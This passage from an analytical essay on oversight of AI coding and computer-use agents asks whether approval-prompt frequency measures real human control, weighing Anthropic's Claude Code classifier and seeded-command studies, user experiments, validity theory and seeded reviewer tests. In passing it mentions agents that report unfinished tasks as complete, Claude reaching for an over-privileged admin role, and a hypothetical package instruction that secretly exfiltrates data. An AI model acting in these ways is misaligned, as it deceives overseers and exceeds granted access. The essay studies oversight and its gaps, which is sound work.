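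On the less favourable reading, experienced users have replaced a check before every action with one that often comes too late. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this reading some support. Developers who were compensating for granting more autonomy would be expected to examine the remaining requests more closely or use more safeguards, but Wu and colleagues found no sign of either. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy in some kind of work also approved some type of action without close review more often, and none of 110 comparisons linked autonomy to the use of a safeguard. However, these are self-reports from a single point in time, and Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may shift their attention from approving to monitoring.

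A simple calculation shows how much the change of strategy would have to explain. Suppose that sessions with and without auto-approval contain equally many turns, and that each type has a fixed interruption rate. If *a* is the rate with auto-approval and *m* the rate with manual approval, then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%,

which gives *a* = 21 per cent and *m* = 1 per cent. For the move to auto-approval to account for the whole rise in interruptions, users would have to interrupt 21 times as often when it is on. This is possible, because people who answer prompts can refuse an action without interrupting. But part of the rise may well have another cause, such as harder tasks, which Anthropic itself mentions.

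The public API showed a similar pattern. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87 per cent of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users may account for a larger share of complex tasks. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

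Several facts needed to decide between the two readings are missing. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. The averages also don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some early approvals may reflect that default more than the user's choice. Above all, the study does not report how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented or how many got through.

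Frequent correction does not guarantee that people catch dangerous faults. Baumann and colleagues report that users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all of the code or none of it. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99 per cent of the committed code, compared with 0.12 when humans had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the users' corrections evidently did not remove the gap.

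Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether humans can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic makes the agent, so it benefits from fewer interruptions. Its proposal nevertheless fits the tracking condition, under which control depends on whether the outcome would change if the human had reason to change it. The study shows that users intervene, but not whether they do so when it matters.

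### Inspecting the record afterwards

Someone who reads an agent's log the next morning can't prevent what it did, but may be able to undo it, work out who was responsible and change the rules for the next run. Claude classed only 0.8 per cent of tool calls on the public API as irreversible, so a reviewer can often still repair the damage. But the damage may have spread by then, and reviewing it this way requires someone to keep a log and read it. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

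Many more developers review the code that the agent has produced, but the finished code may not show that the agent read a file of passwords or called an outside service. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, which was not significantly higher. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes did look more closely at some dangerous actions, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

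Reviewers also have to start again whenever the agent revises its work, because a request to fix one fault can lead to changes elsewhere. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues saved time by relying on test results. That works only if the tests cover what could go wrong, and the agent may have written the tests itself.

### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues combine several of these methods in what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person it acts for sets a normative agenda, an explicit statement of the conditions under which it may work. The agenda is meant to make the agent respond to that person's distal reasons, such as plans and professional duties, as well as to immediate instructions. It has four kinds of content, which for the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence might include the following:

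- **Purposes:** answer routine messages promptly and protect her time for research.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** decline meetings, but never send out unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations:** supervising students matters, even when their requests arrive late.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask her if a case is new, uncertain or high in stakes, or if a worrying pattern develops over many decisions.

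The agent therefore still needs approval, but only where the agenda requires it. The research leader later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats.

Inspection matters because she can't write down everything she cares about in advance. In one example, the agent declines a series of meetings over a week. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice and compete with older commitments. She would have had no reason to object to any single refusal, so approving each one might not have helped. From the weekly pattern, she learns that she holds a commitment she never wrote down, and she can add it to the agenda. Inspection can also reveal conflicts the agenda left unresolved and give the students grounds to object.

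Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which this can fail, and assign the duty to answer for each:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuited to the job | The person who set it |
| Translation | The software can't turn the agenda into a form the agent can follow | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't keep to the agenda while working | The provider |
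| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda, or the records don't allow it | The person who set it, or the provider if the records are inadequate |

Answering for something, in their sense, means owing the people affected an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen, even though the research leader's agenda was sound and she inspected the agent's work carefully. She would still owe an explanation, whether or not she had approved the message that leaked the draft, because she could have taken precautions earlier.

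An organisation could create only an illusion of control by writing an agenda, scheduling inspections and filing reports without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but respond that a real agenda includes reasons as well as rules, that real inspection looks at patterns over many actions, and that the duty to answer remains even if the paperwork is in order. They say these features make an illusion easier to recognise but do not prevent one.

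Their own definition suggests a more demanding check, since an agenda counts as operative only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. If the research leader adds a rule that protects time for students, the agent should turn away fewer of them. If its behaviour stays the same, the agenda is no better evidence of control than a click on "allow".

Anticipatory oversight also takes time. Baum and colleagues expect it to fail in practice if an unsupported person has to carry it out alone, however good the software is. They doubt that current systems meet its technical requirements, and cite tests in which deployed agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if these conditions are necessary for effective oversight and can't be met. Their account therefore doesn't justify removing permission prompts without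 replacing them. It is a philosophical proposal for one person supervising one or more agents, and they leave its effectiveness in practice to future research.

### When software gives the approval

An automated reviewer can apply rules to every action without a person approving each one. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software returns to manual approval.

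Such a reviewer may prevent more harm than tired humans do, as it did in Anthropic's own test. Willison, who writes a software blog, agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses some dangerous commands. Preventing harm does not by itself preserve human control, however, because a reviewer could block every dangerous command and still leave its user with no say in what counts as dangerous.

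Several parties influence what auto mode allows. Anthropic designs the classifier, and improved it after an outside company found attacks it missed. A customer can add its own list of actions that the classifier must never allow, and the administrator of an organisation's account can turn auto mode off. An individual user can switch to another mode but can't have the classifier approve everything. On this point, Anthropic's judgement replaces the user's while auto mode is on. For example, auto mode ignores a user's rule that allows any Python command, because that rule would let commands bypass the classifier.

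The tracking condition helps identify whose control this is. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. If the user had asked for administrative control, there would have been no mismatch, so the block depended on what the user wanted, even though the user approved nothing. If a block would stay the same whatever the user wanted, the people who wrote the rule, who may be at Anthropic or the user's employer, are in control instead of the user, because the block reflects their reasons.

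The tracing condition also requires that someone understand what the reviewer can do and accept responsibility for it. Suppose two companies run the same agent in auto mode and their developers hardly ever see a permission prompt, so both approval frequencies are close to zero. The first company wrote its own prohibitions, reads the log of blocked actions every week, and has named an employee to revise the rules. The second kept the vendor's default and has never looked at the log. If the agent publishes customer data, the first company can say who set the limits and why, but perhaps nobody at the second knew what the limits were.

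## Whether more approvals stop more harmful actions

If approval frequency measured control, fewer harmful actions would get through when agents request approval more often. An ideal test would give many developers the same agent and the same work, and randomly assign them to see many or few approval prompts. It would hide dangerous commands among the ordinary ones and count how many of the dangerous ones the developers approve. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do part of this.

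### One dangerous command per tester

The largest study is Anthropic's test of Claude Code's permission prompts, published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters seeded one clearly dangerous command by replacing the text of a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so clicking "allow" did not run the command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

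The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a human approved, while humans refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
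| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human detection rate is 11.6 to 15.8 per cent (by Wilson's method). The classifier's detection rate was 75 percentage points higher, with an interval from 73 to 78, so chance in the choice of testers can't explain the difference. Requiring both the classifier and a human to allow each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone stopped.

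However, these intervals do not account for the choice of commands. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the classifier's 937 blocks might come from only a few separate judgements, and a different set of commands could produce very different figures for both the humans and the classifier.

The experiment also reports no false refusal rate, so it can't show how well the humans or the classifier could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic says that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block, and takes this as a sign that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks. But it does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

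Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6 per cent catch rate does not show whether every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of catching such a command, or whether one tester in seven would catch nearly all of them and the rest nearly none. In the first case, an employer would have to change the prompts or reduce their number, while in the second it could assign the reviewing to the few people who are good at it. Testing each person with several seeded commands would distinguish the two cases.

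### Detection late in a session

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

A decline of this size greatly reduces the value of additional prompts, but not to zero. Suppose the coding agent's harmful calls occur evenly through its 200 calls a day. Suppose also that its developer refuses 17 per cent of the harmful proposals among the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent of those after that. Three approval policies would then have these results:

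| Policy | Coverage of harmful actions | Average detection rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about 60 calls at random | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Ask about all 200 calls | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Ask about 60 calls that include 80% of the harmful ones | 80% | 15% | 12% |

Ranking the policies by number of prompts would put the first two in the correct order, although the policy with more than three times as many prompts stops less than twice as many harmful actions. It would put the last two in the wrong order.

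Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83 per cent of them even early in a session. An employer who only cut the number of prompts to keep reviewers fresh could not expect them to reject much more than the remaining 17 per cent.

The decline also doesn't show how much approval frequency itself matters. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, since people who approve without reading get through prompts faster. They had probably also worked longer, so they may have been tired of the task, not only the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. The classifier's steady block rate at least suggests the later commands were not much harder to recognise.

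Researchers could isolate the effect of frequency by randomly assigning people to do the same hour of work with either 20 or 100 prompts, and showing both groups a dangerous command at the same minute. The effect could be larger than in the comparison of early and late prompts, because people who expect 100 prompts may skim from the first one, or smaller, if the hour of work was more tiring than the prompts. The records of people who approved more of agents' code over seven months don't isolate the effect of frequency either.

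### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic checking in ordinary use. It took Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for a fully reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for damage like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

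Among flagged sessions, harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions only, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto-mode sessions at different rates. Suppose they flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 1 in 250 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they also flag attempts that the classifier blocked. Then 100,000 manual sessions would include about 6 flagged sessions with serious harm, and 100,000 auto-mode sessions would include about 10. Auto mode loses its advantage if its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Accounts that agree to share their data may also differ from those that don't.

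Users also chose their own mode, and their reasons could affect the result. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause production-level harm, so they could have more harmful actions even if manual review doesn't make harm more likely.

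Sessions with manual approval may also contain many actions that nobody approved, because these sessions keep the broad allow-rules that auto mode sets aside. Part of the gap may therefore come from harmful actions that no human was asked to review, rather than from ones that a human approved without paying enough attention.

The grading may also be unreliable. A model judged what each user had asked for, and it might have treated a click on "allow" as a partial request, which would make manual approval look safer than it was. Anthropic does not report how often human graders agreed with the model or how many sessions it compared. Chance would be unlikely to explain the difference between 6.3 and 2.4 per cent if each group had 1,000 sessions, but it plausibly could if each had 100. The comparison fits the experiment's result, but on its own it is weak evidence that automatic checking caused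 less harm.

### What carries over to ordinary work

The rate for developers at work may be higher or lower than the testers' 13.6 per cent. The testers had little reason to protect a test environment, whereas someone who runs a web shop would lose real orders. They also knew less about the files than a project's owner would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious. Real harmful commands can look routine, so they are harder to catch. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify a general weakness of this field, which is that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight.

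Other experiments in which people judged an agent's work found much higher detection rates:

| Study | Share of items that were harmful or wrong | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | One prompt per session | 14% |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, hidden defects in code | One task in three, and another third had visible faults | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45% |
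| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The rarity of dangerous prompts may explain part of the difference between the studies' results, as it does in visual search, but the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of harm. If rarity does matter, the experiment with one dangerous prompt per session is the best guide of the four to ordinary work, though developers may see dangerous commands even less often than that.

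Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make auto mode the default, and it says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The figures may still be right, and a 75-point gap could remain large even if the design had serious flaws. But Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and outsiders can't tell how much the choice of commands favoured the classifier.

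Willison accepts the company's case against constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of its claims about malicious instructions. He imagines a software package whose documentation includes an instruction to fetch some files with a helper program, which secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He is not sure that any version of auto mode could prevent this, so he looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That would reduce the number of harmful actions an agent can take, regardless of who reviews them.

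### Experiments that varied the number of approvals

Yan's simulated day comes closest to a direct test of approval frequency. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 113 participants each used one of three designs:

- **Full approval:** participants decided on every action.
- **Model filter:** a language model had already allowed 8 of the necessary actions, and participants decided on the other 10.
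- **Own rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then decided only on actions for which their rule was "ask".

| Design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Actions beyond the task blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model filter | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
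| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

Requiring approval for every action gave the best protection, which supports using approval counts as a measure of control. It also did little harm to the agent's usefulness, since 94 per cent of the necessary actions went ahead, compared with 97 per cent under the model filter.

The comparison between full approval and the model filter is especially useful because both designs showed participants all 7 excessive actions, but the filter reduced approval frequency from 100 to 56 per cent. The blocking rate was about 6 points lower with the filter. A rough 95 per cent interval, worked back from Yan's published intervals and assuming that participants varied about equally in each group, runs from 17 points lower to 6 points higher, so more prompts may have helped moderately or not at all.

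If people miss excessive actions because they are tired or because such actions are rare, participants should have been better at detecting them under the model filter, where they saw fewer prompts and 70 per cent of those prompts concerned excessive actions, up from 39 per cent. The experiment found no sign of this. However, the whole study took about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about what happens after 50 prompts.

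The model filter blocked 54 per cent of the excessive actions and the participants' own rules blocked 40 per cent, with almost the same number of prompts. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between full approval and own rules remained statistically reliable. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, while participants under full approval approved 40 per cent. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that took effect under their own rules. Yan can't explain why people who had written rules approved more, and the comparison includes only the actions that their rules turned into prompts. Participants were assigned at random at first, but everyone recruited later joined the rules group. The pattern was similar among those assigned at random.

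Some excessive actions are harmless. Under full approval, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Excluding that action raises the blocking rate from 60 to 68 per cent. A stricter test is whether people followed their own stated wishes. Participants who wrote rules received 56 prompts for excessive actions that they themselves had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24.

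*Plan-Then-Execute* varied approval more sharply. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, for six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants had to approve or correct each step, while others let the agent carry out its plan automatically. When participants could not edit the plan, the results were correct 54 per cent of the time with automatic execution and 53 per cent of the time with step-by-step approval.

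Rubber-stamping does not explain this result, because 114 of the 124 participants who approved each step changed at least one action that the agent proposed. Approval helped when the agent made a mistake that its user could recognise. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and step-by-step approval raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 per cent. On a flight booking, the share fell from 98 per cent without approval to 91 per cent with it, and on setting an alarm it fell from 95 to 89. Only the improvement on the trip was statistically significant, but the averages suggest that people's interventions can also introduce errors.

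### When an early check saves work

Approval can also help users catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' errors. The participants typically looked at the final result, searched the agent's steps from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. One participant said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

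Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of when to ask. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the first mistake occurs at step *m* with probability

*p*^(*m*−1)(1 − *p*).

If each step has a success probability of *p* = 0.9, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time. A check takes some of the user's time but shortens the search for a mistake and reduces the work to redo. The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that minimises the expected total time. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent. Once the user has verified the first step, the best plan is to check after the second and third steps, then let the agent run to the end. The best plan has fewer checks when the agent is more reliable.

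In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the times the model recommended, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the intermediate checks.

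This is good evidence that one approval at the end can be too few. It doesn't show that more are always better, because the experiment had no group that checked every step. The experiment also measured time rather than harm. In the model, a user who checks will see whether the work so far is correct. That is far from what happened with Claude Code's permission prompts. If users missed most mistakes, extra checks would take time without saving much rework.

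### Changing the approval instead of the number

Some experiments improved oversight without increasing the number of decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, every volunteer judged 12 requests, but overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the conventional prompt and 81 per cent with the consequence display. An approval count would not distinguish these groups.

Human supervision can also help when people approve by default. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs and supervised recordings of the agent Operator doing eight others. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and required more mental effort.

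Another way to reduce harm is to have the agent propose fewer bad actions. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which varied how users delegated work and how closely they took part. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping visible problematic actions to the same extent. Based on interviews and comments, participants' interventions seemed to depend on both the controls they had and whether they could recognise that a risky moment required their judgement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement is not enough to make oversight effective.

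Replacing many small approvals with one large one doesn't guarantee careful review either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers decided once per task whether the agent's code was ready to hand over. They could read it, run it and question the agent for as long as they wanted, but resolved only 28 of 71 hidden defects. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved a defect and 3.5 when they did not.

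Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring system without a human. They ran two small open-weight models on tasks containing malicious instructions, and had the system block any critical action that it judged a violation or could not assess. Unauthorised actions took effect in 6 of 120 runs for one model, down from 52, and in 7 of 120 for the other, down from 58. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These results support Anthropic's finding that automatic checks can prevent far more harm than conventional prompts, and they include the effect on legitimate work, which Anthropic's experiment left out. Many more legitimate tasks went uncompleted when the system's records were incomplete, because blocking every uncertain action reduced the share completed to 77 per cent.

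Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person only the actions that software can't assess, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. People would then receive few prompts, but dangerous actions that the software misclassifies as safe would still go unreviewed.

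## How to validate an autonomy scale against oversight outcomes

A measure can be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. A count of an agent's prompts shows how often it asks, but not whether it is under control, because control also depends on what the approvers notice and what they can change. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argues more generally that validity is a property of what a score means and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself.

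### Measuring control without a perfect standard

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with an outcome that everyone accepts. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle can check whether high scorers later do the job better. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed the harder case in which no available outcome fully captures the property. They proposed defining the property by its place in a network of predictions, which they called a nomological network. A test of anxiety, for example, should correlate with sweating under stress and with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class. Successful predictions like these support the test, while repeated failures weaken that support.

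For human control over an agent, the network might include these predictions:

- Approvers who see more of an action's effects are better at telling harmful proposals from acceptable ones.
- Approvers with less time for each proposal catch fewer harmful ones.
- Fewer harmful actions take effect when more of them reach an attentive human.
- People with different aims get different results from the same agent.

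Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a new measure can surpass the standard first used to check it. People originally judged heat by touch. Mercury thermometers agreed with touch only roughly, but they gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists later explained why they worked. People no longer use touch to correct thermometers. Approval counts may likewise give a rough first sense of control that helps researchers find better measures and then becomes less important.

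AI researchers have often skipped this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and almost half came with no evidence or argument for their validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends Cronbach and Meehl's method for claims about what models can do. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies construct validity to the automated evaluation of agents.

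*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the present question. It rates 19 studies for construct validity, content validity and how well their results would carry over to real use, and none did well on the last. But it considers only systems that resist control and leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions that become too complex or opaque for them to oversee. Reflexive approval is closer to the passive kind, so the ratings don't cover it.

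### Six tests of approval frequency

The tests below all assess one claim, that approval frequency measures meaningful human control. They combine criteria from Messick and from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which stresses that validity is a matter of degree.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and little else. According to Messick, a measure can fall short by leaving out important parts of the construct or by varying for unrelated reasons. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an American case, investigated by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which software chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Costs depend on access to care as well as on need, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. Approval frequency lacks content validity as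 a measure of control because it doesn't rise when an approver gains knowledge, time or a real power to refuse, and it changes when a vendor splits one command into two.

Reliability means getting the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Approval frequency should likewise stay the same when people's control does. Two auditors with the same log will get the same figure, and the researchers who judged human involvement from code for Cihon and colleagues mostly agreed. But bundling commands into scripts changed the coding agent's figure from 30 per cent to either 75 or 7 per cent without changing which commands needed permission, so approval frequency is reliable only if everyone uses the same definition of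 an action.

If approval frequency measured control, it would also agree with other measures of control, which psychologists call convergent validity. Deployments with more approvals would have higher detection rates and outcomes that depended more on the approver's wishes. These other measures must be independent. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, re-examined a 1934 study in which students rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings therefore reflected the method more than the traits. Similarly, *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI, notes that a new intelligence benchmark may agree with older ones only because they all reflect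 model size and the amount of training data.

If an approval count and an autonomy level both come from one settings file, they will agree simply because they share a source. Approval frequency agrees only weakly and inconsistently with independent measures of control. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or reject every action blocked the most excessive ones, but in Anthropic's test, detection fell as prompts accumulated. A developer who approves everything has an approval frequency of 100 per cent but no influence on the result.

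A measure can also fail by agreeing too well with something else. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1936 study of a test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at about 0.28 on average, but at about 0.36 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The test gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. Approval frequency should in the same way be distinguishable from three things that are not control:

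- **Capability.** Anthropic's staff intervened less often as Claude became more successful, which could reflect a better agent as easily as weaker oversight.
- **Caution.** A nervous vendor, or an agent that is often unsure of itself, will produce more prompts whether or not anyone reads them.
- **Low-risk work.** An agent that only reads public web pages may never need to ask, and nobody loses control over anything important.

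Approval frequency can change with each of these while control stays the same, so it fails this test too. Nobody has measured how much it changes.

The most practical way to validate an autonomy scale is to test whether agents that ask for approval more often do less harm, after allowing for the kind of work they do. Experiments so far have found at most a moderate benefit from more approvals and have not proved that approval frequency predicts outcomes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. An assessor who went by the amount of review would have rated the first system about a third more controlled than the second, although their results were equally reliable.

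The last step is to examine the effects of using the measure. Disclosing approval frequency is harmless, but making it a target is risky. If a regulator rewarded high approval frequency, vendors could add prompts for trivial actions, which would give users more reason to click by reflex or turn the checks off. Messick counts harmful effects against a measure's validity only if they arise from a flaw in the measure, such as leaving out part of the construct. These effects would count against approval frequency because it omits the quality of review.

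### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September 2026, proposes an autonomy scale whose levels depend partly on how approvers behave. Banks would make a testable claim about each agent they deploy, specifying its autonomy tier, its setting, the kinds of action it may take and the controls around it. Hsu, a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, now works partly at MLCommons, a non-profit behind the proposal.

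| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but can't act | None needed, since a person does the task |
| T1 | Performs single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover |
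| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system, which moves to a tested safe state |

An agent whose limits nobody has specified gets the status U, for unprofiled.

For an agent to qualify as T2, the bank must set it to require approval and show that people review what they approve. The evidence includes approval latency, how often reviewers edit or refuse proposals, whether the prompt displays the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also includes seeded tests, in which the bank gives reviewers proposals that are materially wrong but harmless. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept proposals reflexively, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings require. An agent can therefore change level because its approvers became careless, which could not happen under the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues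 proposed.

Reflexive acceptance is hard to recognise from a log, however, because a careful reviewer of a very reliable agent also rarely edits or refuses anything. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that banks will have to test in practice which indicator values should separate the tiers. They also ask whether tests of reviewers' complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Seeded tests and sampled reviews are the most informative of the indicators they list, because only these compare a reviewer's decisions with a known right answer.

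T3 may also be too generous a label for an agent whose approvers click by reflex. A T3 agent is supposed to recognise uncertainty and hazards and hand over to a person who can deal with them. An agent built to ask about every material action may have no way to recognise them, and a reflexive approver is a poor fallback. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable, so the tiers rank agents by independence rather than safety.

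### How to run a seeded test

A useful seeded test requires more than hiding one dangerous command among the prompts. An employer could run one as follows:

1. Collect harmful proposals from past incidents and near misses. They should represent the mistakes that matter in this job, including some that look routine.
2. Add harmless proposals that look odd, to measure the false refusal rate.
3. Insert both kinds among real prompts at random times, and make sure that neither answer has any effect on the agent's work.
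4. Record the decision, the review time and what evidence the reviewer opened.
5. Tell the reviewer afterwards which proposals were tests and what was wrong with them.

Recording the evidence can show where a review failed. In one task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the seeded defect made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Across the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, programmers produced evidence that could have revealed it in 35 but fixed it in only 28. So in at least seven tasks they had the evidence but didn't fix the defect, and giving them more information would not have been enough.

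The tester and the reviewer also need to agree on what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's standards for an agent's work are subjective and change as they go. If the reviewer considers a seeded deletion acceptable, the test will record a disagreement as a missed error.

Seeding errors may also change the behaviour it measures. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. When they gave an error rate of 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. Developers who know that seeds are coming may also check more, though this experiment is not evidence about people. If they do, a short test would overstate how many errors they normally catch. If the employer kept seeding permanently, the higher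 detection rate would become normal, and the test would also serve as a safeguard.

Planted flaws could also test a chain of reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If those 50 were a random sample of the flags, a flagged flaw would have a 0.05 per cent chance of reaching a person, but in practice other software filters the flags first. An evaluator would learn almost nothing about such a system from the share of work that people review, and could learn more by planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people.

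### An experiment on frequency and information

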